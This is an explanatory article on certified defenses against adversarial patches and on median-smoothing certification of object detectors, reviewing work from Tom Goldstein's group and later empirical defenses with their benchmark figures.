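# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and certified object detection in Tom Goldstein's research

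## Adversarial patches and the failure of heuristic defenses

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make a computer-vision model err. On a screen it often looks like a square of garish noise, and in the physical world it can be a sticker on a sign or a print on a shirt. Most defenses against patches are heuristic. Researchers test them by attacking the defended model and reporting how often it still gets the answer right. A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a given image and model, no attack of a stated kind changes the output.

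Two 2020 papers from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland gave the first certified defenses of their kind. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* protects image classifiers against patches, and *Detection as Regression* protects object detectors against a different kind of attack. Ping-yeh Chiang is the first author of both papers, and Goldstein is the last, the position usually given to the head of the group. Ahmed Abdelkader also worked on both. Renkun Ni, Chen Zhu and Christoph Studer of Cornell worked on the patch paper, and Michael Curry, Aounon Kumar and John Dickerson worked on the detection paper.

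### The invisibility cloak

Goldstein had already worked on attacks. An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, which makes it harder to fool. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. A detector starts with hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap any given object. It scores each one for "objectness" (how likely it is that something is there), keeps the best and discards others that overlap it. Suppressing one candidate doesn't help an attacker, because the next best takes its place. To hide a person from the detector, the attacker has to lower the scores of all the overlapping candidates at once. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give a similar explanation for why patches trained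 on classifiers usually fail on detectors.

Zuxuan Wu, Ser-Nam Lim, Larry Davis and Goldstein trained an adversarial patch the way one trains a network. They ran a detector on 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They pasted the patch over every person the detector found, with random changes of brightness, contrast and angle, and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the detector's objectness scores. Their objective penalised only scores above −1, a little under the detection threshold of zero, so that training did not use the patch's capacity to reduce scores that were already low enough.

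Researchers usually measure detectors by average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. On a retrained copy of YOLOv2, a popular fast detector, the adversarial patch cut AP for people from 62.7 to 7.5. A plain grey patch cut it only to 47.1, so hiding part of the body explains less than a third of the drop.

The attack was weaker in the physical world than in digital images. Printed posters still worked, but they worked poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the pattern exploits something specific the detector has learned. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did not work well against other detectors. In the detection paper, Chiang and colleagues write that they know of no real-world adversarial attacks "in the wild", so the case for defenses in 2020 rested on demonstrations.

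### Two threat models

A certificate holds only within a threat model, the exact set of changes it assumes the attacker can make. The two papers use threat models that differ more than they first appear to.

In the patch paper, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and any defense, which makes the attack white-box. The attacker places a square of fixed size anywhere in the image and sets each pixel inside it to any value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), but cannot change pixels outside it. Because the attacker can leave some pixels in the square unchanged, a guarantee against square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square.

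The attack in the detection paper is L2-bounded, meaning the attacker may change every pixel in the image as long as the square root of the summed squared changes stays under 0.36. Spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, a change of that size shifts each colour value by only about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Turning a 5×5 colour patch from black to white changes 75 numbers by 1, since each of its 25 pixels has three colour values. The L2 norm of the change is √75, or about 8.7, which is about 24 times the limit of 0.36. Even turning a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of √3, or about 1.7, nearly five times the limit.

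*Detection as Regression* does not certify detectors against patches, and it lists patch attacks as future work. But its review of attacks includes printed patches and the invisibility cloak, so a quick reader could think that the paper defends against them. Conversely, a patch certificate gives no protection against faint noise outside the patch.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

For a classifier $f$, the quantity that matters is the share of images it still labels correctly after the worst patch the threat model allows:

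$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\min_{p,\,l}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\big]$$

Here $A(x,p,l)$ is the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$, $y$ is the true label, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is hard to find because nobody can try every patch, and a gradient-based search may settle on one that is far from the worst.

Researchers can measure *empirical adversarial accuracy* by running an attack and counting the images that the model still labels correctly. This is an upper bound on the true figure because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. A high empirical score can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. *Certified accuracy* counts only the images that the model labels correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists. It is a lower bound, since an image without a proof may still be safe.

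### Two defenses, and how they broke

Before 2020 the two published defenses for this threat model both cleaned the image before the classifier received it.

Hayes (2018) introduced the Digital Watermarking defense in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treating a patch like a watermark to be removed. His method computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer. In natural images those pixels are fairly scattered. A patch dominates the answer, so it shows up as a dense cluster, and the method blacks out any cluster that is large enough. On 400 photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images, the defense corrected the classifier's answer on 63% of the images where an untargeted patch covering 2% of the image had fooled it. It also made the classifier misclassify 12% of clean images.

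Local Gradient Smoothing locates patches from the pixels alone, without using the classifier. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that neighbouring pixels differ sharply inside a patch. They measured those differences across the image, selected the 15×15 blocks where the average was high, and darkened each pixel there in proportion to how sharp the change was. The paper reported that a 42×42 patch reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, while with smoothing accuracy was about 71% on both clean and attacked images.

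Both papers had considered an attacker who knows about the defense. Hayes described how an attacker could get around his own method by scattering the altered pixels. When 2% of the pixels were changed across the whole image, the share of rescued images fell from 98% to under 5%. Scattered pixels are not a patch, though, so this left open whether the defense held against a compact one. Naseer and colleagues tested their method against Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack on defenses that contain a step with no usable gradient. BPDA runs the defense as normal but replaces that step with a simple stand-in when it computes gradients. They found smoothing by far the most resistant of the defenses they compared.

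Chiang and colleagues repeated the tests with the same classifiers. They first built patches against the classifier alone, without accounting for the defenses, using a standard method that repeatedly adjusts each patch pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's error. With this attack they mostly reproduced the published scores. They then optimised the patches against the classifier and defense together. For Digital Watermarking they used BPDA, treating the masking step as if it did nothing when computing gradients. They did not need this approximation for Local Gradient Smoothing because the gradient of its darkening step was enough to guide the attack, even though the block selection has no useful gradient.

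| Defense on ImageNet | Attacker | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker in these tests could place patches only in the image's corners, where they rarely cover the object. The low figures are upper bounds, and an attacker free to choose the location might well push them lower.

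With that freedom, and with a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images in ten classes), the accuracy of Local Gradient Smoothing fell from 22.1% to 0.5%, about the same as an undefended model's 0.4%. Digital Watermarking fell from 59.3% to 15.6%. Both defenses depend heavily on their settings, and neither original paper gave a procedure for choosing them. Chiang and colleagues tuned them by trial and error for these CIFAR-10 figures.

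The 59.3% under attack is odd because the same defended model scored only 45.3% on clean images. This happens because Digital Watermarking always removes the most influential region of an image, which is the patch when a naive patch is present and the object when there is none. Naseer and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ImageNet, where Digital Watermarking scored 52.8% on clean images and 67.7% under attack, and they gave the same reason. A higher score under attack than on clean images mostly shows how easy that attack's patches are to find.

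On the same CIFAR-10 task, the interval-bound defense in the patch paper had a certified accuracy of 24.9%. This is low by ordinary standards, but it is a guaranteed minimum, and the accuracy of both heuristic defenses had fallen below it.

### Empirical defenses since then

Heuristic defenses have persisted and become much better on the usual tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine empirical and two certified defenses in a common evaluation. They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, which they pasted into 94,000 images. Against patches meant to hide people, average AP was 30.7 with no defense. The three best defenses were NutNet (76.5), which uses a generative model to locate regions unlike ordinary image content; PAD (76.1), which relies on a large segmentation model; and NAPGuard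 (75.9), a detector trained to spot patches.

Five years after an attack broke it, Local Gradient Smoothing came fourth in this comparison, at 71.6. It ranked that high because the attackers knew the detector but not the defense, which is again the naive setting.

Zheng and colleagues separately tested adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defense. Local Gradient Smoothing was easy to bypass by adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards smooth patches. SAC, which finds patches with a segmentation network, was also easy to defeat. PAD's performance barely changed, which they attribute to the complexity of its segmentation model, since this makes it hard to optimize a patch through it. This is evidence for PAD's robustness, but it shows only that one search for an attack failed, as the BPDA test on Local Gradient Smoothing once did, and a better search may be found.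 PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, and in photographs of printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

The evaluation also undercuts the premise behind smoothing. Patches that resemble natural pictures, such as dogs or cartoons, slip past most defenses, and the common explanation was that they contain fewer sharp pixel changes. Zheng and colleagues measured this and found little difference from ordinary patches. They blame training data instead: defenses learn what typical patches look like, and natural-looking ones fall outside that experience. (Natural-looking patches also do less harm. Two such methods left undefended detectors with an AP above 70, against 34 to 44 for three conventional ones.)

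Zheng and colleagues rate empirical defenses above certified ones. With one patch per scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, the empirical defense NutNet had an AP of 87.4, while the certified defenses ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard had 69.2 and 68.5. They also object that certified defenses need strict assumptions about the size and number of patches, and that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The objection about assumptions is fair, but the score comparison is weaker because it measures AP under a single attack, which is not what a certificate is for. Local Gradient Smoothing also beat both certified methods, with 78.4, even though Zheng and colleagues report that an informed attacker can bypass it fairly easily.

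A stronger alternative is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images to make it more resistant to attacks. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it produces some of the most robust models, but they left it out of their comparison because it offers no guarantees and training against patches in every position would have taken more computing power than they had.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training against patches. During training, the method places a patch at a random spot inside an object's bounding box, divides it into 64 pieces, and keeps the half of them where the detector's error is most sensitive to the pixels. It then adds faint noise to the whole image, changing pixel values by at most 4 on a 255-point scale. It adds this noise because some attacks cover an entire outfit, and training on bigger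 patches made the detector worse. To save time, the method uses "free" adversarial training, a 2019 technique that Goldstein co-authored, in which one backward pass updates both the model and the attack. Training a Faster R-CNN detector took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 for an earlier adversarial-training method that used only whole-image noise.

The PBCAT evaluation used adaptive attacks against every defense. Against a printed-style patch, the PBCAT detector had an AP of 77.6 for people, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing texture, it scored 60.2 and 56.4, while the undefended detector scored close to zero. On clean images it lost less than a point. The preprocessing defenses did much worse. Jedi, which removes regions of high entropy, was the best of them against the patch at 64.4. NAPGuard scored 47.0, and Local Gradient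 Smoothing scored 24.1, which was worse than no defense. None of these preprocessing defenses scored above 6 on the textures.

This is the strongest empirical result of the group, and adversarial training has the advantage that it does not hide gradients from the attacker. But its gains are uneven. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP under one of the textures was only 16.8. Every figure is still only an upper bound on worst-case performance.

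Li and colleagues compare PBCAT only with other empirical methods because, they say, certified ones work only under "quite tiny perturbations" and are slow to run. The two works they cite for this, *Detection as Regression* and an earlier paper on smoothing classifiers, both certify L2-bounded changes. The description is accurate for *Detection as Regression* (2020), which certifies changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.36 and runs the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image. It does not describe DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker, which certify against patches and which Li and colleagues did not test.

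## Proving robustness to patches with interval bounds

To certify an image, Chiang and colleagues had to prove that no patch could change its label, without trying every patch. They used interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits on every value in a network, layer by layer, ending with the class scores. If the lower limit for the true class is above the upper limit for every other class, the image is certified.

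Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues had already used IBP against L-infinity attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). In these attacks, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to a small amount ε, so each pixel starts with a narrow interval around its actual value. Chiang and colleagues changed the starting intervals for patches. A pixel under the patch gets the interval [0, 1], since the attacker can give it any value, and a pixel outside the patch gets an interval of zero width.

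### From pixel intervals to a certificate

A linear layer, which for this purpose includes a convolution, multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$. If the inputs lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, IBP takes the midpoint and half-width of each interval and computes the limits for the next layer from those:

$$\mu = \frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2}$$

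$$\overline{z}^{\,\prime} = W\mu + b + |W|\,r, \qquad \underline{z}^{\,\prime} = W\mu + b - |W|\,r$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. A negative weight flips an interval but doesn't make it narrower, so the widths always add up. Most networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, IBP simply applies it to both limits:

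$$\overline{z}^{\,\prime} = \max(0, \overline{z}), \qquad \underline{z}^{\,\prime} = \max(0, \underline{z})$$

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. At the end, the worst-case margin over a class $y$, for a patch at location $l$, is the true class's lower limit minus the upper limit of $y$:

$$\underline{m}_y(l) = \underline{z}_{\text{true}}(l) - \overline{z}_y(l)$$

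The intervals cover a patch at only one location, so Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation for every location and keep the smallest margin for each class. They certify the image if none of these minimums is negative.

Suppose an image has three pixels, $x = (0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4)$, and a patch covers one of them. There are two classes, and the true class leads the other by

$$m = x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5x_3 + 0.3$$

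On the clean image, the margin is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.1. The attacker's best move is to make a pixel black if its weight is positive and white if its weight is negative.

| Patch covers | Worst value | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| pixel 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

The IBP formula gives the same answers. With the patch on pixel 2, setting that pixel to 0.5, the midpoint of [0, 1], makes the margin 1.3. The half-width of 0.5 times the weight of 2 is 1, so the margin lies between 0.3 and 2.3. The smallest margin over the three locations is 0.3, which is positive, so the image is certified.

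A certificate has to cover every patch location. Checking only locations 1 and 3 would give a worst case of 1.8. The error is harmless here because the true worst case, 0.3, is still positive. But if the constant in the formula were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the three margins would be 1.5, −0.1 and 1.4, and the same incomplete check would certify an image that an attacker can break by blackening the middle pixel.

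### Loose bounds and certificate training

The limits are exact in the three-pixel example because each pixel enters the sum once, but over several layers they are usually too wide. Suppose one layer copies a value $x$ in [0, 1] into two neurons and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP returns the interval [−1, 1] because it tracks only each copy's range. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains more generally that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between a layer's inputs, and that the excess width grows through further layers.

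An interval can be too wide but never too narrow, so the error never produces a false certificate. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP bounds each neuron independently, so its limits generally don't correspond to any particular altered image. A negative worst-case margin may mean that a successful patch exists, or only that the intervals are too wide.

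On an ordinary network the limits can be too wide to certify much. Gowal and colleagues found that a network can learn weights for which they are fairly tight, provided that the limits are part of its training. Chiang and colleagues call this certificate training. Ordinary training feeds the class scores into cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Certificate training feeds in the negatives of the worst-case margins instead:

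$$\text{loss} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(-\underline{m},\ y_{\text{true}}\big)$$

The true class's margin over itself is zero, so the loss falls as its margins over the other classes rise above zero. Wide intervals and wrong answers both lower those margins, so training narrows the intervals and reduces errors.

This kind of training is unstable, so Chiang and colleagues adopted two remedies from Gowal and colleagues. The first starts with intervals of zero width and widens them slowly, over the first 61 of 100 passes through the training data for handwritten digits and the first 121 of 200 for CIFAR-10. The second merges the last layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. If a hidden value has the same weight in two classes' scores, it cancels in their difference. Subtracting the weights before computing the bounds preserves this cancellation, which bounding the two scores separately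 would lose, as in the $x - x$ example.

They left out another stabiliser, a loss that mixes in ordinary training on clean images, because it didn't improve their certificates, though it might have helped clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned such methods systematically for L-infinity attacks and found that shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one was crucial for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated that tuning for patches.

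After certificate training, loose bounds cause few missed certificates. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with an exact but slow solver on CIFAR-10 networks trained with IBP. At ε = 8/255, IBP certified 31.6% of the test images and the solver 32.0%. At ε = 2/255 the gap was larger, 44.1% against 50.0%. Chiang and colleagues had no exact solver for patches, but accuracy under their attacks gives an upper limit on true robustness. For a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, a small certified network had 24.9% certified accuracy and 29.1% accuracy under a gradient attack, so its true robustness lies roughly between those figures. The upper figure is approximate because they ran the attack on only 400 images. The looseness mainly limits what the network can learn, because training restricts it to weights that keep the interval bounds tight.

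### Training on a sample of locations

An $n \times n$ patch can sit in $(m-n+1)^2$ places on an $m \times m$ image. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 784 possible locations, so all-patch training, which uses every location, needs 784 interval calculations per image at every step. A 42×42 patch on a 224×224 image has 33,489 possible locations.

For any one image, the loss depends only on the smallest margin for each class, so with ten classes, at most ten of these locations determine it. Finding them is hard, so Chiang and colleagues tried two workarounds.

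Random-patch training picks a few patch locations at random at each step and treats the worst of them as the worst overall. Guided-patch training chooses locations using a second network, a U-net, which outputs a map laid out like the input image. The U-net predicts the worst-case margin for every location and class. The method then samples one location per class, weighted by those predictions, runs IBP on the chosen locations, and trains the U-net to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual margins.

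Both methods can underestimate the worst case during training, which makes the training signal less accurate but does not invalidate the proof. After training, Chiang and colleagues run IBP at every location for each test image, whichever method trained the network. They consider this much computation acceptable at evaluation time.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The first four rows are averages over three small networks, one fully connected with a single hidden layer and two convolutional. The last row shows the best results from a much larger network with five wide convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. GPU hours are for the 2×2 patch.

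| Training | Clean, 2×2 | Certified, 2×2 | Clean, 5×5 | Certified, 5×5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 50.9% | 39.9% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 56.4 |
| Guided, 10 locations | 52.4% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Random, 10 locations | 51.9% | 35.6% | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Random, 1 location | 53.6% | 21.6% | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Large network, sampled | 65.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 30.3% | 22.4 |

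For a given small network, training on all locations gives the best certificates, by three or four points. But training on ten random locations takes about a seventieth of the computation, which makes it feasible to train a larger network. The larger network improves the certificates by far more than sampling reduces them. Training it on all locations was impractical. Chiang and colleagues estimated that this would take 360 hours. That is probably about 1,440 GPU hours, because they ran all-location training on four GPUs and the times listed beside the estimate are elapsed hours.

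They also report that guided training consistently beats random training by a slim margin, which is true of the averages but not of every individual result. With the two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ten random locations did slightly better than ten guided ones for both patch sizes. The large network's best 5×5 result was 30.3%, from 20 random locations in 15.4 hours, while 20 guided locations reached 29.6% in 23.8 hours. For the 2×2 patch, guided training did better, with 51.9% against 50.8%. The U-net evidently learns something about where the worst patches are, but it isn't clear that this is worth the running time.

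Training on too few patch locations can leave a network with almost no certified accuracy. The fully connected network, trained on one random location per step against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, compared with 11.0% for the four-layer convolutional network. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so training on one location should help with others. But shared weights can't fully explain the difference, because the fully connected network did better than both convolutional ones on MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

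Chiang and colleagues tried another shortcut, bound pooling, which merges the intervals of neighbouring patches partway through the network and carries one wider interval through the remaining layers. Unlike sampling, pooling covers every location, so its margins remain valid lower limits, though much looser ones. Pooling blocks of 16 neighbouring locations cut the training time of a four-layer network on MNIST by about a third, but certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch fell from 59.7% to 38.3%.

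On MNIST, the full method works well against very small patches. With a 2×2 patch, the best small network had 91.6% certified accuracy and 98.5% clean accuracy. With a 5×5 patch, which covers about 3% of the image, certified accuracy dropped to 62.0%. CIFAR-10 is harder, and *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) soon overtook the method there, certifying 57.6% of images against the 5×5 patch. On MNIST, the interval method still had higher certified accuracy.

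### Other shapes and scattered pixels

A line of 25 pixels doesn't fit inside a 5×5 square, so a certificate for the square doesn't cover it. Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks trained against square patches are also robust to other shapes of similar area. They computed new certificates for each shape from that shape's own intervals, so any robustness that carries over comes from training.

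| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6% | – | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8% | – | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

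The paper calls the transfer "surprisingly good", with losses of no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST and no more than 6% on CIFAR-10. That description fits compact shapes, and on CIFAR-10 it is nearly right for every shape, although the 16-pixel rectangle loses 7.9 points. It overstates the MNIST results, where only six of the eleven comparisons stay within five points and certified accuracy against a 25-pixel line falls from 59.7% to 32.4%. Such a line runs almost the full width of a digit image and may look like a pen stroke, which could explain why it does so much more harm than on CIFAR-10. Part of the rectangles' loss comes from size, because some have slightly more pixels than the square and the table gives the worst of those tried.

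IBP can also handle a sparse attack, in which the attacker changes any $k$ pixels, adjacent or not. Only the first layer's limits need to change. In a greyscale image a pixel can move by at most 1, so a neuron's value can move by at most the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights:

$$\overline{z}_i = W_i x + b_i + \text{top}_k\big(|W_i|\big), \qquad \underline{z}_i = W_i x + b_i - \text{top}_k\big(|W_i|\big)$$

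This takes a single interval calculation per image, since there are no locations to go through. But every neuron's limits assume that all $k$ changed pixels fall where they affect that neuron most, even when no single attack could do this to all neurons at once. This works badly for convolutions with small filters, because a few pixels can cover most of a filter. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first layer's filters to 11×11, but a plain fully connected network still did better on CIFAR-10 with ten changed pixels, with 25.6% certified against 13.8%. Random Ablation, an earlier defense that classifies an image from small random sets of its pixels, reached 45.0% on that test with a larger network. On MNIST, IBP did better, with 86.8% against Random Ablation's 29.2%.

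### Why the method stops short of ImageNet

Chiang and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that the defense in its current form "is unlikely to scale to ImageNet". They don't separate the causes, but their results and later work suggest three.

The most obvious of these is the number of patch locations. Going from a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 to a 42×42 patch on a 224-pixel image multiplies the interval calculations per certificate by about 43, and each calculation runs through a much larger network. Random and guided training avoid this extra computation during training but not during certification. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, object that inference with this method needs a separate pass for every patch position. This is true of computing the certificate, but predicting the label alone takes one ordinary pass.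 A safety system that needs a guarantee for each image as it arrives would still have to run every pass.

Loose bounds would remain a problem even with only one location to check. ImageNet classifiers are usually deep, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that IBP's bounds widen and often become vacuous on deep networks. Gowal and colleagues had tried IBP on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, against an attacker who could shift each pixel by up to 1/255. That needs only one interval calculation per image, because there are no patch locations to check. They certified 6.1% of the images, which is well above chance with 1,000 classes but far from useful.

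The third cause is lost clean accuracy, which caps certified accuracy because a certificate counts only if the label is right. In the same ImageNet test, clean accuracy was 16.0% with IBP training and 51.2% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues' large network has a clean accuracy of about 89% after ordinary training, but only 65.8% when trained for certificates against 2×2 patches and 47.8% for 5×5. Limited tuning in early work may explain part of that loss, since Kaulen and colleagues got noticeably better clean accuracy from old IBP methods by tuning them properly. But against larger L-infinity perturbations, they found only marginal gains since IBP training began. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is still about 35%, with clean accuracy in the mid-fifties at most.

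## Certifying object detectors with median smoothing

Interval bounds were already too loose and too slow for a deep ImageNet classifier, and detectors are harder to certify than classifiers. A detector outputs a list of boxes whose length varies by image, and each box has four coordinates and a label. An attacker can therefore succeed by moving a box off its object, removing a box or adding a false one, even if no label changes.

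The detector also produces its list in several stages. The last, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best-scoring candidate boxes and discards others that overlap them, so a small change to one score can decide which box survives. Size is another obstacle. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation through a YOLO detector on 640×640 images may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

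Chiang and colleagues treated the whole detector as a black box that turns an image into numbers, rather than analysing any of these stages. They then used randomized smoothing to bound how much an L2-bounded attack (not a patch) can change those numbers.

### Why averaging fails

Randomized smoothing builds a new model that runs the original on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. For a classifier, it takes a majority vote. Each copy has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the label "cat". Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that after any change to the image with an L2 norm of at most ε, the share is still at least

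$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The bound works because the noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image have heavily overlapping distributions, so no model's outputs can differ much between the two sets. In the detection paper, σ is 0.25 and ε is 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. A 95% vote for "cat" then cannot fall below 58%, so the label stays "cat".

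A box coordinate is a number, so the obvious substitute for a vote is an average. If the coordinate always lies between $l$ and $u$ and its average over the noisy copies is $g(x)$, a similar bound applies after rescaling:

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\eta - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; g(x+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \eta = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right)$$

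Suppose the left edge of a box has an average position of 208 in an image 416 pixels wide. This is halfway across, so η is 0 and the bounds are 416 × Φ(−1.44) and 416 × Φ(1.44), or about 31 and 385. They span about 85% of the image's width.

The bounds would be just as wide if every noisy copy put the edge at exactly 208, because the formula uses only the average. A detector that outputs 0 half the time and 416 the other half has the same average, and a small attack on it could move that average a long way. The bounds are also narrower near the image's border than in the middle, so the protection would depend on where an object is.

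### The median and its percentiles

Chiang and colleagues replaced the average with the median. Write $h_p(x)$ for the $p$-th percentile of the detector's outputs on noisy copies of $x$. Their lemma states that for every change δ with an L2 norm below ε,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

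For the median, $p$ is 0.5, so the two percentiles are Φ(−1.44) and Φ(1.44). The median output on the attacked image therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs on the clean image.

The proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no vote on whether it is at most $t$, where $t$ is the 92.5th percentile on the clean image. The vote is yes for 92.5% of the noisy copies of that image. By the classifier bound, an attack can lower that share only to Φ(1.44 − 1.44), which is 50%. At least half of the outputs on the attacked image are therefore still at most $t$, so the new median is too. The lower bound follows in the same way. Because the proof uses only yes-or-no votes, the result doesn't depend on the coordinate's range, and the lemma holds even for an unbounded quantity.

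Suppose the noisy outputs for the edge at 208 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The two percentiles are then 1.44 standard deviations above and below 208, so the median stays between about 201 and 215. For a detector whose output flips between 0 and 416, the median bound is rightly as wide as the image.

Chiang and colleagues have to estimate the percentiles, so they run the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image and sort the outputs. The 1,850th value is an estimate of the 92.5th percentile, but by chance it may be too low. The number of samples below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, so they can calculate the probability that the value at a given position in the sorted list is at least the true percentile. They use the first position where this probability reaches 99.999%. The upper bound is then roughly the 1,900th value and the lower bound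 roughly the 100th, which are close to the 95th and 5th percentiles of the sample.

The certificate is statistical, unlike one from interval bounds. Each bound has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. An image with 20 boxes needs 200 bounds, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%.

### From a list of boxes to a certificate

The lemma applies to one number at a time, so the detector's output must be converted into a fixed-length vector in which each position means the same thing for every noisy copy of the image.

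The pipeline begins with a denoiser because a detector trained on clean photographs performs poorly under noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Denoising doesn't weaken the proof, since the lemma holds for any function, including a denoiser followed by a detector.

Detectors list their boxes in no fixed order. If the detector lists a dog and then a car for one noisy copy, but the car first for another, the first slot mixes two objects and its percentiles span the distance between them. Sorting the boxes by position mostly fixes this, but one extra box still shifts every later box by one slot. Chiang and colleagues therefore bin the boxes by label and by cell of a 3×3 grid, and sort within each bin. A dog that the detector finds in only some of the copies then has no effect on the bounds for cars.

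The method pads shorter lists with infinity. If a slot's upper bound is infinite, an attack might make that box disappear, so the box gets no certificate. The method treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its upper and lower bounds are equal.

Chiang and colleagues point out that the median, unlike the average, always returns something the detector output. This is true of each coordinate but not always of the whole box, because the pipeline takes the median of each coordinate separately and can combine edges from different noisy copies of the image.

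The last step compares the bounds with the true box using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Each of the four coordinates has a lower and an upper bound, which gives 16 extreme boxes, and the lowest IoU occurs at one of them. If that IoU is above 0.5, the box is certifiably correct. For a true box of 100×100 pixels and a prediction centred on it, bounds of 10 pixels either way give a worst case of 0.64, when the predicted box shrinks to 80×80. Bounds of 15 pixels give 0.49, and the certificate fails. For an object 30 pixels across, the bounds can be only about 4 pixels either way.

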